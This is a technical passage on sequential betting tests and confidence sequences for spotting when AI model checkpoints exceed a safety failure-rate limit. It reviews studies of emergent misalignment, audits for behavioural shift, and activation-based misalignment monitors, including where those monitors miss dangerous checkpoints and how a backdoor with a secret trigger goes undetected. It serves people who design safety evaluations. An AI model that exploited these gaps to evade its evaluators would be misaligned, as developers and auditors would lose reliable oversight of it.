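The test raises an alarm when the logarithm reaches ln 20 ≈ 3.00. At a growth rate of 0.0267 per item, this takes roughly 3.00 / 0.0267 ≈ 112 items.

The actual average is about 127 items. An alarm always comes on a failure, which typically raises the wealth to around 30, and this extra growth takes about 15 more items. Half of all alarms come by about item 90, but a few take several hundred items. Polson and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, the expected time to an alarm is ln(1/α) divided by the growth rate, plus a correction that grows no faster than the square root of ln(1/α).

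Because this formula uses the logarithm of the threshold, a stricter level requires fairly few extra items. Lowering α from 5% to 1% raises the threshold from 20 to 100 and the estimated number of items from 112 to 172.

### Wald's test and the limits of speed

This alarm test is Wald's sequential probability ratio test without the lower threshold, at which the analyst accepts the null hypothesis. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for two fixed hypotheses, no test with the same error probabilities needs fewer observations on average than the version with both thresholds.

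Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, give the corresponding limit for tests that only raise alarms. They consider every test that has a false-alarm probability of at most α and is certain to raise an alarm eventually if the alternative is true. The expected number of items is at least ln(1/α) divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For a true failure rate θ and a limit m, the divergence is

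θ ln(θ/m) + (1 − θ) ln((1 − θ)/(1 − m))

For 6% and 2% this is 0.0267, the same as the growth rate above. Any such test must therefore average at least 112 items when the true rate is 6%, and the simple test with factors 3 and 0.959 comes within about 15 items of that minimum.

### If the true rate is not 6%

The guarantee against false alarms holds whatever target alternative the evaluators choose, but detection can be much slower if that target differs from the true failure rate. The table compares the bet aimed at 6% with a bet aimed at the true rate. Each number of items is ln 20 divided by the growth rate, so it excludes the extra items due to overshooting the threshold.

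| True rate | Growth, bet aimed at 6% | Items to an alarm | Growth, bet aimed at true rate | Items to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −0.0075 | often never | 0.0022 | 1,350 |
| 4% | 0.0039 | 760 | 0.0079 | 380 |
| 6% | 0.0267 | 112 | 0.0267 | 112 |
| 10% | 0.0724 | 41 | 0.0843 | 36 |
| 15% | 0.1294 | 23 | 0.1813 | 17 |

If the problem is worse than the evaluators expected, their low estimate delays the alarm only slightly. At a true failure rate of 15%, the alarm comes after about 23 items instead of 17.

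A true rate of 3% is harder to detect. The checkpoint exceeds the limit, but the wealth tends to shrink because the stakes are too large for such a small excess of failures. The bet breaks even at a true rate of about 3.65%, and below that an alarm requires unusually many failures. At a true rate of 3%, the wealth raised to the power 0.347 is a test martingale, and it equals about 2.8 when the wealth reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever raising an alarm is therefore at most about 35%.

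Sokolova and Sokolov warn that, in clinical trials, a bet tuned to an effect much larger or smaller than the real one may have very little power. They advise treating the bet as a design choice and simulating its performance beforehand.

Some of the delay at low rates is unavoidable. Even a bet tuned to the true rate needs about 5,000 items when that rate is 2.5%. Agrawal and colleagues show that the delay is slightly longer for a test that must eventually detect every rate above the limit. As the true rate approaches the limit, the test's expected number of items grows at least in proportion to (1/K) ln ln(1/K) along some sequence of rates, where K is the divergence. The extra ln ln(1/K) factor comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which also makes ordinary tests fail when they run indefinitely.

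### Why maximise the logarithm of wealth?

It may seem odd to judge a bet by its expected logarithm when the aim is to get rich. To compare bets, it helps to write them all in one form. Let x be 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and let m be the limit. Each item multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(x − m)

where λ sets the size of the stake. With m = 0.02, a λ of about 2.04 gives the factors 3 and 0.959. The largest possible value is 1/m = 50, which stakes everything on a failure.

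At a true rate of 6%, the expected factor is 1 + 0.04λ, so λ = 50 gives the highest expected wealth. A bettor who chooses it triples their money on average with each item, but has a 94% chance of losing everything on the first one. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues call this "betting the farm". Once the wealth reaches zero, it stays there regardless of later evidence.

The same gap between average and typical wealth explains the result at a true rate of 3%. With the bet aimed at 6%, expected wealth grows by 2% per item and exceeds 24,000 after 500 items. But a checkpoint that fails 15 of the 500 items leaves the bettor with about 0.02. The average is so high because of very rare runs with many failures.

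Maximising the expected logarithm avoids ruin, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In 1956 John Kelly proposed this criterion for repeated bets, and in 1961 Leo Breiman proved several of its long-run advantages. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues note that, for independent observations, it also minimises the expected time to reach a threshold as α becomes small. For pass/fail items, the best stake at a true rate θ is

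λ = (θ − m) / (m(1 − m))

This gives bets of 2.04 for a rate of 6%, 0.51 for 3% and 6.63 for 15%. These are the same as the likelihood-ratio bets for those rates, so Kelly's criterion and Wald's ratio lead to the same test.

The fastest tests can also be combined into an e-process that grows as fast as possible. In *Optimal sequential tests yield log-optimal e-processes*, Ram and Ramdas (2026) start with a family of alarm tests at ever stricter levels, each as fast as possible in the limit. They give each test a suitable weight and add up the weights of the tests that have raised an alarm so far. The sum is an e-process with the best possible growth rate. In this limiting sense, raising alarms as fast as possible and growing wealth as fast as possible are equivalent goals.

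### Spreading the money over several alternatives

Evaluators who don't know what failure rate to expect can split their starting capital, for example by putting a third each on bets aimed at 3%, 6% and 15%, and let each part run separately. The total wealth is the average of three supermartingales, which is also a supermartingale, so the alarm threshold stays at 20. Statisticians call this the method of mixtures.

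After 8 failures in 120 items, the stakes on the three bets have grown by factors of about 8.1, 61.7 and 1.2. The average is 23.7, which is still enough for an alarm.

The mixture always has at least a third of the wealth of its best component. In the worst case, that component has to reach 60 instead of 20, which takes ln 3 divided by its growth rate in additional items. At a true rate of 6%, that is up to 41 more items. At 15%, the alarm comes after about 23 items, as it does with the bet aimed at 6%. At 3%, the alarm takes about 1,850 items, but it is now certain to come eventually.

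The evaluators must choose the weights before seeing the data, and every alternative in the mixture must be above 2%. A bet on a 1% failure rate would grow with each pass, so at a true rate of 0.5% its expected factor would exceed 1 even though the checkpoint is acceptable.

A mixture is a good default when several failure rates are plausible, because it protects against a poor guess with only a modest, predictable loss of efficiency.

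### Bets that learn from earlier items

The evaluators can also keep a single bet and adjust its stake as results arrive. Before each item, they estimate the failure rate from the earlier results and choose the stake based on that estimate. The guarantee still holds because they set each stake before they see the item's result.

Using the observed failure rate as the estimate is dangerous. If the first item fails, the observed rate is 100%, so the evaluators stake everything on the second item failing and lose it all if that item passes. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues recommend smoothing the estimate. For example, the evaluators could start as if they had already seen 3 failures in 50 items. After 8 real failures in 120 items, their estimate would be 11/170, or 6.5%, and λ would be 2.28. Whenever the estimate falls below 2%, they stake nothing.

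A mixture's capital shifts towards the components that predict best, and for some weightings the mixture is identical to a learned bet. For example, spreading the capital evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 100% is the same as betting on each next item with an estimated failure rate of (k + 1)/(n + 2), after k failures in n items.

Many evaluations give partial credit or have a grader rate each response between 0 and 1. The distribution of these scores is unknown, so a likelihood ratio can't be calculated, but the bet 1 + λ(x − m) still works. If higher scores mean worse behaviour and the limit m on the mean score is 0.02, a score x of 0.3 gives a factor of about 1.57 when λ is 2.04. The null hypothesis is now about the mean score, so many mild failures can count as much as a few severe ones.

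Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that nothing is lost by using this form. If scores can have any distribution between 0 and 1 with a given mean, every test martingale is a product of such bets, with predictable stakes. They also propose several ways to choose λ. One of the simplest takes the mean μ and the variance σ² of the earlier scores and sets

λ = (μ − m) / (σ² + (μ − m)²)

with a cap at a fixed fraction of 1/m. The stake grows when the mean is far above the limit and when the scores vary little.

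This shortcut works poorly for rare failures because its approximation is accurate only when each item changes the wealth slightly, and here a failure triples the wealth. For an observed failure rate of 6%, the formula gives a λ of about 0.69, which is a third of the best stake and raises the estimated time to an alarm from 112 items to 167. The suggested cap at half of 1/m does not help, since it allows stakes of up to half the wealth. For pass/fail items, putting a smoothed estimate into the exact formula for the best stake works better.

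### From alarm tests to a confidence sequence

An alarm shows only that the failure rate is above 2%. To find out how far above, evaluators can run the same kind of test against every possible rate at once. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas describe the procedure in four steps.

1. For each candidate rate m between 0 and 1, take the null hypothesis that the true rate is exactly m.
2. Start a separate account with a wealth of 1 and bet against that hypothesis.
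3. Reject m if its account reaches 20.
4. After each item, report the set of candidates that remain.

With probability at least 95%, these sets contain the true rate at all times simultaneously, so they form a confidence sequence. The procedure excludes the true rate only if the account for bets against that rate reaches 20, and by Ville's inequality the probability of this is at most 5%. The other accounts don't affect the guarantee, so testing infinitely many rates requires no correction for multiple testing.

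The accounts need sensible bets. If each one bet on a failure rate of 6%, the interval would never close in on a true rate of 10%. An even mixture over all rates avoids this problem, and the evaluators can calculate every account directly. After k failures in n items, the account against m holds

W(m) = 1 / [(n + 1) · C(n, k) · m^k · (1 − m)^(n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n.

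For 8 failures in 120 items, the candidate failure rates with W(m) below 20 run from about 1.5% to 17.2%. For 60 failures in 1,000 items, they run from about 3.6% to 9.2%. An ordinary 95% interval for 8 failures in 120, computed by Wilson's method, is narrower, at about 3.4% to 12.6%, but it is valid for only one planned look.

After 8 failures in 120 items, the confidence sequence does not exclude 2%, although the alarm test has already reached 62. The confidence sequence's value against 2% is only 3.7, because its mixture put most of its weight on high failure rates that turned out to be wrong, and because it has to test for rates below each candidate as well as above. A developer who mainly needs an alarm at 2% should therefore use the alarm test for that decision and the confidence sequence to estimate the failure rate.

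Evaluators may also keep only the candidate failure rates that have been inside every interval so far, because the guarantee covers all times together. The reported interval then never widens. If no candidate is left, either an event with probability at most 5% has occurred or one of the assumptions is false.

For scores between 0 and 1, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas split the capital for each candidate in two, betting one part that the true mean is higher than the candidate and the other that it is lower. With suitable stakes, the remaining candidates always form an interval. In simulations with low-variance scores, these intervals were much narrower than those from earlier methods. Scores usually have low variance when failures are rare. *Proposer of the vote of thanks to Waudby-Smith and Ramdas* (2023), a comment published with the paper, reports that the new methods beat the best known bounds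 in practice, sometimes by a vast margin, even for samples of fixed size.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) applies this construction to language models, building confidence sequences for a new model's average correctness on a fixed set of questions. It uses earlier models' results to predict which questions will be most informative, though simple random selection did as well or better on some of the paper's datasets.

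## What is being tested when the model keeps changing?

The running example tests one fixed checkpoint. During training the model changes between tests, so evaluators who follow it from checkpoint to checkpoint have to decide which claim about the whole series they are trying to reject. There are three natural null hypotheses:

- Every checkpoint tested so far is within the limit.
- The average failure rate over all the items so far is within the limit.
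- Nothing has changed since a baseline checkpoint.

The table applies them to four invented training runs, each with five equally tested checkpoints and a limit of 2%.

| Failure rates at the five checkpoints | Every checkpoint within the limit | Average within the limit | No change since the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% | true | true | true |
| 1%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 5% | false | true (1.8%) | false |
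| 5%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | false | false | true |
| 2%, 1.5%, 1%, 0.5%, 0.5% | true | true (1.1%) | false |

A developer most needs to catch the second run, but the average doesn't reveal the problem. A test for change has no change to detect in the third run, which is dangerous throughout, and may raise an alarm in the fourth, which only gets safer. The first null hypothesis is therefore usually the right one for a safety limit.

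### Fresh items make the dependence between checkpoints harmless

Each checkpoint is trained from the one before it, so their failure rates are closely related. Developers also react to results, for example by filtering the training data after a bad score, returning to an earlier checkpoint or saving an extra one. A valid test doesn't have to model all this.

Suppose the evaluators are about to test checkpoint 7. The record includes everything that led to this checkpoint, so given the record, its failure rate θ is fixed, even if unknown. The evaluators draw a new item at random from the declared distribution, and the model fails it with probability θ. As in the running example, the wealth does not grow on average if θ is at most 2%. If every checkpoint is within this limit, the same is true for every item, so the wealth is a test supermartingale across the whole training run. An alarm threshold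 of 20 therefore still keeps the total probability of a false alarm at or below 5%.

The tester may also use earlier results to choose which checkpoint to test next and how many items to give it. The argument fails if items are reused, because a model's earlier answers to a question help predict its later ones.

An alarm from this test means that at least one tested checkpoint exceeded the limit, but not necessarily the current one. Suppose checkpoint 3 is unsafe and the wealth is 15 after it is tested. The developers then repair the model, but a single chance failure on checkpoint 4 raises the wealth to 45 and triggers the alarm. The alarm is correct because checkpoint 3 exceeded the limit, but it occurs while the evaluators are testing an acceptable model.

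### Fixed stakes also test the running average

If the stake λ is the same for every item, the test controls false alarms about the average too. Let θ_i be the probability of failure on item i, given the record before it. The expected value of that item's factor is 1 + λ(θ_i − m), where m is the limit. Dividing every factor by its expected value gives a test martingale N_t, so the wealth is

M_t = N_t × Π (1 + λ(θ_i − m)), multiplied over i = 1, …, t

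Positive numbers with a given sum have their largest product when they are all equal. The product on the right is therefore at most (1 + λ(average − m))^t, where the average is taken over θ_1 to θ_t. If this average is within the limit, the product is at most 1 and M_t is at most N_t. By Ville's inequality, the probability that N_t ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 while the average is within the limit is also at most 5%.

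The wealth is an e-process for this null hypothesis but not a supermartingale, because it grows on average during a bad checkpoint even if the good checkpoints outweigh the bad one. A mixture of several fixed stakes also gives an e-process, but a stake that varies with the results does not. For example, in the second run of the table, a bettor who stakes nothing on the first four checkpoints and then bets on the fifth profits from its 5% failure rate, although the average failure rate is only 1.8%.

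So an alarm from the fixed-stake test supports a stronger conclusion than the evaluators may need, but it comes later. A test that is unlikely to reject while the average is acceptable must react slowly when a bad checkpoint follows a long run of good ones.

### How good checkpoints delay the alarm

Suppose the evaluators test ten checkpoints on 100 items each, and every one has a failure rate of exactly 2%. The expected change in the logarithm of wealth per item is

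0.02 × 1.0986 − 0.98 × 0.0417 ≈ −0.0189

Over 1,000 items the logarithm falls by about 18.9 on average. A wealth that began at 1 is now typically around six billionths.

The failure rate then jumps to 6% at the eleventh checkpoint. To reach the threshold, the logarithm now has to rise by 3.0 + 18.9 = 21.9 instead of 3.0, which takes roughly 820 items instead of 112. Even if the model failed every item, reaching the threshold would take twenty items.

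The delay is longer when earlier checkpoints fail less often. If the first ten checkpoints never failed, the logarithm would fall by 41.7, and the alarm would take about 1,670 items.

*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes the same weakness in monitors that decide when a prediction model needs retraining. A martingale with a fixed threshold works well early on but becomes less efficient as its value falls, which is bound to happen while nothing is wrong.

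### Restarting at each checkpoint

The simplest remedy is to begin a new test, with a wealth of 1, at every checkpoint. Running each test at 5% would bring back the original problem of many separate tests, so the evaluators have to divide the 5% among them. If they don't know how many checkpoints there will be, they can give checkpoint k the level

α / (k(k + 1))

These levels are α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the infinite series sums to α, so the total stays below α however long training lasts.

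At the eleventh checkpoint the threshold is 20 × 11 × 12 = 2,640. To reach it, the logarithm of the test statistic has to rise by 7.9, which takes about 295 items at a failure rate of 6%. That is more than the 112 items of a single test but far fewer than 820. An alarm also identifies the checkpoint responsible.

But restarting the test at each checkpoint discards the evidence from earlier ones. If each checkpoint still gets only 100 items, the eleventh must fail about 11 of them to raise an alarm, and at a failure rate of 6% the probability of an alarm is less than 5%. If the next checkpoints are equally bad, the test of each one still starts with no evidence, and its threshold is higher than the last.

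### A mixture over possible change points

Evaluators can keep the evidence by letting each account continue through later checkpoints. They divide the starting capital of 1 in advance, reserving w_k = 1/(k(k + 1)) for an account they open at checkpoint k, and leave that money idle until then. Each account is a bet that the trouble begins at the checkpoint where the account opens.

They don't need to track the accounts separately. If A_k is the total in all open accounts after checkpoint k, and L_k is the product of the factors for that checkpoint's items, then

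A_k = (A_{k−1} + w_k) × L_k

The evaluators raise an alarm when the total reaches 20. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) uses these weights and this recursion for a monitor that opens a new account at every observation. The proof that the threshold is valid adds the idle money, which is 1/(k + 1) after checkpoint k, to the open accounts. The sum is a supermartingale that starts at 1.

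In the example, the mixture takes about 285 items to raise an alarm after the jump. This is only slightly better than restarting, but the items can now come from several checkpoints. With 100 items per checkpoint, the alarm would typically come during the thirteenth checkpoint.

Most of the remaining delay comes from allowing for an unlimited number of checkpoints. If the developer knows that the run will have at most twenty, using twenty equal shares shortens the delay for late changes. The account opened at the eleventh checkpoint then has to grow 400-fold instead of 2,640-fold, and the alarm comes after about 215 items.

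### Bounding the time between false alarms

A third remedy changes the guarantee. At each checkpoint, the evaluators open a new account with a full unit of capital, instead of a share of the original unit, and they raise an alarm when the accounts' total capital reaches a threshold c. Statisticians call this the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. A related procedure, CUSUM, tracks only the largest account.

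The total is no longer a supermartingale, because new money keeps arriving. But if every checkpoint is within the limit, the total minus the number of accounts opened is a supermartingale. So the expected number of accounts opened by the time the total reaches c is at least c, which means the evaluators will on average test at least c checkpoints before the first false alarm.

Processes of this kind are called e-detectors. By definition, their expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected time elapsed, whereas an e-process has an expected value of at most 1.

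The table compares the methods for a jump from 2% to 6%, with 100 items at each earlier checkpoint. The figures do not account for the overshoot at the threshold.

| Method | Guarantee if every checkpoint is within the limit | Items to an alarm after 10 good checkpoints | After 50 good checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuing account | At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 820 | 3,640 |
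| Restart at each checkpoint | The same | 295, all on one checkpoint | 405, all on one checkpoint |
| Mixture over change points | The same | 285 | 400 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts, c = 100 | At least 100 checkpoints on average before a false alarm | 165 | 165 |

The last method has a constant delay because it never runs short of capital. Its false alarms are rare, but evaluators should expect some over a long enough period. The probability of a false alarm within the first K checkpoints is at most K/c, which is 20% for twenty checkpoints and c = 100. Raising c to 400 lowers this bound to 5% and makes the procedure identical to dividing the capital into twenty equal shares.

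An experiment with real data shows a similar trade-off. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of alarm on monitors for prediction models. The stricter alarm had a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, while the looser one averaged 20,000 observations before a false alarm. On superconductor data, the average delay after a harmful change was 176 observations with the stricter alarm and 150 with the looser one. The delays were 183 and 145 on bicycle hire data, and 121 and 104 on medical spending data.

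For a single training run with a known maximum number of checkpoints, splitting the 5% false-alarm probability equally among the checkpoints is hard to improve on, since it keeps the overall guarantee and requires moderately stronger evidence at each checkpoint. A bound on the average time between false alarms suits a team that monitors one model after another for years, because limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm would eventually require very strong evidence.

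### Testing for a change from a baseline

Sometimes there is no agreed limit. A company that has evaluated one version of a model at length may want to know whether later fine-tuning has changed its behaviour, or a regulator may want to check that the model behind a public interface is still the one it certified. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents an anytime-valid test for these cases that needs only the models' responses, not their weights.

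1. The auditor gives the same new prompt to the baseline model and the current model.
2. A scoring program rates each response between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. Call the scores b for the baseline and b′ for the current model.
3. The auditor multiplies the wealth by 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′), where φ is a small neural network whose output always lies between −½ and ½.
4. The auditor retrains φ on all the scores so far, to make the bets as profitable as possible, and goes on to the next prompt or batch.

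If the two models' scores have the same distribution, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same expected value and the expected factor is 1. The network learns only from earlier scores, so the bets are predictable. The network can also detect changes that leave the average unchanged, such as a few extremely toxic responses among many milder ones.

Almost any fine-tuning changes a model a little, so the auditor can set a tolerance ε. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two score distributions as the largest difference in the average of φ that any permitted network could produce. The null hypothesis is that this distance is at most ε. Dividing every factor by e^ε keeps the test valid, because the expected factor is then at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1.

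The experiments used three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, at a significance level of 5%. The researchers created unsafe versions by fine-tuning each model on 50,000 harmful responses, and saved ten checkpoints during training. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on five collections of tasks unrelated to toxicity also made it more toxic. Another comparison used Aya-23, a multilingual model, to test for changes in translation quality.

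| Comparison | Tolerance ε | Runs and largest sample | Share of runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each original model with itself, new random seed | 0 | 24 runs, 4,000 prompts | 4.2% (Llama), 0% (Mistral), 0% (Gemma) |
| Llama 3 8B with its unsafe checkpoints | 0 | 48 runs each, 2,000 prompts | almost 80% for the closest checkpoints |
| Llama 3 8B with five versions tuned on unrelated tasks | 0.0038 | 24 runs each, 4,000 prompts | 100% |
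| Llama 3 8B with Aya-23-8B, translation | 0.0072 | 32 runs, 2,000 prompts | nearly all, within 100 prompts |
| Llama 3 70B with Aya-23-35B, translation | 0.0604 | 10 runs, 600 prompts | none |

The tolerances come from changes that an auditor might accept. The 0.0038 tolerance is the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. The two translation tolerances are the distances produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. For the 70B model, the examples raised the translation score almost to that of Aya-23-35B, which may explain why the last comparison produced no alarms.

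The false alarm figures are good but come from few runs. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard comparison of two samples, raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the three models when the researchers repeated it after every batch. With 24 runs, 8.3% is two false alarms and 4.2% is one, so the case for the betting test rests on its proof rather than on this comparison.

With a tolerance above zero, one fine-tuned model produced three false alarms in 24 runs at two of the settings. Richter and colleagues put the probability of this at no more than 8.6%, but that is the probability of exactly three false alarms. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would produce three or more about 12% of the time, so chance is a plausible explanation.

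Choosing the tolerance is a more serious difficulty. The distance depends on the best possible network, which the auditor can only approximate. For two of the unsafe checkpoints, the estimate kept rising until the researchers had used the entire dataset of prompts. The proof holds for the true distance, so an auditor who sets ε from a small sample may be allowing less change than intended, and some alarms will then come from acceptable models.

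The test also ignores the direction of a change. Aya-23-8B triggered it because it translates much better than Llama 3. A developer who worries only about deterioration can bet on the difference in failures instead. Let x be 1 if the baseline fails an item and 0 if it passes, and x′ the same for the current model. The factor

1 + λ(x′ − x − δ)

with a stake λ between 0 and 1/(1 + δ), tests the null hypothesis that the failure rate has risen by at most δ. Getting safer then only loses the bettor money.

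Neither version is likely to find a change that appears only on rare inputs, such as a backdoor that a secret phrase activates. Richter and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the lack of good programs for scoring behaviours such as deception.

### Monitors that learn what is normal

Conformal test martingales test whether the distribution of observations has changed, without needing a limit or a second model. The monitor scores how unusual each new observation is and ranks that score among all the scores so far. If the observations all come from the same distribution, the newest score is equally likely to take any rank. The bettor wagers that some ranks will come up more often than others, and is unlikely to win much unless the distribution changes.

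Farran's PITMonitor applies this idea to the reliability of a model's probability forecasts. In 10,000 simulated streams of 5,000 observations each, with a change at the midpoint, it raised a false alarm before the change in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 observations for an abrupt change and 1,919 for one that spread in stages. ADWIN is an established detector that doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms over the whole stream. Its delays were much shorter, at 27 and 115 observations, and it raised fewer false alarms on these streams.

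Such monitors have a limited time to detect a change, because observations made after it gradually join the comparison group. The ranks then even out again and the evidence stops growing. Vovk and colleagues saw this in a test that switched from white wines to red, where the red wines gradually stopped ranking as unusual in some versions of the monitor. PITMonitor can also raise an alarm when forecasts improve.

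Prinster and colleagues address a related problem, harmless changes in the kind of inputs a model receives. Their monitor, WATCH, reweights earlier observations to match the new inputs and raises an alarm only if the model's errors still look unusual. In tests with slightly corrupted images, it raised roughly a third as many unnecessary alarms as an unweighted monitor. They leave generative models and AI agents to future work.

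These methods suit a deployed model that is supposed to stay the same. In a training run, the developer changes the model on purpose, so the null hypothesis that nothing has changed is false from the first step, and rejecting it gives little information about safety.

### How quickly unsafe behaviour appears

The delays matter more if a model can become unsafe suddenly. Some of the best evidence on this comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions.

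Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code for about 40 training steps and compared them with versions trained on secure code. Only two models became misaligned in both of two runs, and three more in one. In the largest, DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference between the two versions stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply. In the other affected runs, the last safe checkpoint came between steps 12 and 36, by which point the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all twelve models sooner, on average after they had learned only 39% of the task.

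These dates are probably somewhat late, because Schreiber and Goldstein call a checkpoint safe if its difference from the secure version is not statistically significant, and a test can easily miss a small real difference.

The increases can also be large, and dilution is mainly a problem for small ones. In a separate set of experiments, one version of Llama 3.1 8B ended with 29% misaligned responses after training on subtle misinformation. If the running example jumped to that rate after ten good checkpoints, even the single continuing account would raise an alarm after about 76 more items, and a restarted test would do so after about 27.

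Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) reported those experiments in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They looked for a warning sign inside the model that would take less compute to check. They found seven directions in the model's internal activations that correspond to traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they measured how far the model had moved along each direction, and a statistical model trained on earlier runs converted these seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The monitor flags a checkpoint if the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

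On 468 checkpoints from 36 new runs of four models, the monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of the 251 others (2.0%). It rarely gave advance notice. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it first flagged four before the measured rate crossed 6%, sixteen at the checkpoint where the rate crossed 6%, and four later.

These error rates are per checkpoint, from one set of experiments, and don't guarantee an error rate for a whole run. Each run had 13 checkpoints, so if false flags were independent, a 2% rate would produce at least one in 23% of harmless runs. In fact, the monitor flagged none of the 12 runs that stayed harmless, and all five false flags came in runs that later became dangerous. This is encouraging, but with only 12 harmless runs, the true share of harmless runs flagged could still be as high as about 22%.

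The labels are uncertain too. Nghiem and colleagues measured each checkpoint with one response to each of 72 prompts, so five misaligned responses were enough to put it over the 6% threshold and label it dangerous. A checkpoint with a true misalignment rate of 4% would get that label about 16% of the time. With 13 checkpoints in a run, some first crossings of the threshold may be due to chance.

The monitor also depends on conditions like those in which the researchers calibrated it. When they updated all of a model's weights, instead of only a small set of added weights as in calibration, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a larger Qwen model, it missed all dangerous checkpoints before recalibration and 16% afterward. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began.

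An evaluator can combine such a monitor with a betting test. Under the first null hypothesis, the evaluator can use earlier information to choose which checkpoint to test and how heavily, so a flag can trigger a larger batch of fresh items without affecting the 5% guarantee. False flags then lead only to some extra testing, but if the monitor misses a dangerous checkpoint, the betting test may have too few items to detect it.

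## Can the same method show that a checkpoint is safe?

The absence of an alarm doesn't show that a checkpoint is safe, because the level α limits the chance of a false alarm but not the chance of a missed one. In the running example, with a limit of 2% and a bet aimed at 6%, a checkpoint that fails 6% of items gets through 120 items without an alarm 37% of the time.

Falling wealth is a little more informative than the absence of an alarm. If the true rate is 6% or more, the reciprocal of the wealth is a test supermartingale. At a true rate θ, each result multiplies the reciprocal by θ/3 + 1.043(1 − θ) on average, which equals 1 at 6% and is smaller at higher rates. Once the wealth falls to 1/20, for example after 72 passes in a row, the evaluators can reject every rate of 6% or more at the 5% level. Wald's original test uses a lower threshold of this kind. But the developer's limit is 2%,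 and the low wealth does not rule out rates between 2% and 6%.

### Betting that the checkpoint is safe

To clear a checkpoint, the evaluators have to reverse the null hypothesis. It becomes "the failure rate is at least the limit", and the error they control is a false clearance. They now bet on passes. With a limit m, and x equal to 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, each item multiplies the wealth by

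1 + λ(m − x)

where the stake λ lies between 0 and 1/(1 − m). If the true rate is m or higher, the expected factor is at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that an unacceptable checkpoint ever reaches a wealth of 20 is then at most 5%.

Suppose the limit is 1%. A fair bet on an event with a 99% probability pays very little. Staking everything multiplies the wealth by 1/0.99, or about 1.01, after each pass and loses it all on a failure. Reaching 20 takes 299 passes in a row. No other betting strategy can shorten this, because a checkpoint that fails exactly 1% of items has a probability of just over 5% of passing 298 in a row. The required number of passes grows as the limit falls, from 149 for a limit of 2% to 2,995 for 0.1%.

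The boldest bet also fails to clear many good checkpoints. A checkpoint with a failure rate of only 0.2% has a 55% chance of passing all 299 items, and if it fails even one, this bet never clears it.

A more cautious bet, aimed at a failure rate of 0.2%, multiplies the wealth by 0.998/0.99 ≈ 1.008 after a pass and by 0.002/0.01 = 0.2 after a failure. Each failure takes about 200 extra passes to offset. The table shows when this bet clears a checkpoint and how likely it is to have done so by then.

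| Failures so far | Items needed | Clearance by then, true rate 0.2% | Clearance by then, true rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 373 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 574 | 71% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 775 | 83% | 4.1% |

If the true failure rate is 0.2%, clearance takes about 620 items on average. A similar calculation gives only about 73 items for an alarm at the 1% limit if the true rate is 5%. Showing that a checkpoint is safe takes more items than showing that it is unsafe because, when failures should be rare, a single failure is much stronger evidence than a single pass. Clearance takes far more items when the true rate is closer to the limit. Even with the best stake, it takes about 1,940 items at a true rate of 0.5% and about 13,800 at 0.8%.

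Evaluators can run the alarm test and the clearance test on the same items. A false alarm is possible only if the checkpoint is within the limit, and a false clearance only if it is over, so each test can use the full 5% error rate. The result is an alarm, a clearance or no decision yet. A developer who treats "no decision yet" as a clearance is again taking the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety.

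### When failing to detect harm counts as approval

A developer can easily make the same mistake when comparing an update with the model it replaces. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) contrasts two release rules. Under a no-detected-harm rule, the developer releases the update unless the data show a significant decline. A non-inferiority rule requires the data to show that any decline is within a stated tolerance.

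In the worked example, the update lowers the average score by 0.20 when the tolerance is 0.05, so it is clearly harmful. The estimated change is normally distributed with a standard error of 0.10, and both rules use the 5% critical value of 1.645.

- The no-detected-harm rule adds a margin of 0.1645 to the estimate and releases the update if the result is at least −0.05. An estimate of −0.2145 is good enough, so the harmful update gets through with a probability of about 0.558.
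- The non-inferiority rule subtracts the margin instead. The estimate has to be at least +0.1145, which happens with a probability of about 0.00083.

Worse data make the no-detected-harm rule more lenient. If the standard error were 0.30, the update would have an 87% chance of release under this rule and a 1.6% chance under the non-inferiority rule. A developer using the no-detected-harm rule would therefore have an incentive to test less.

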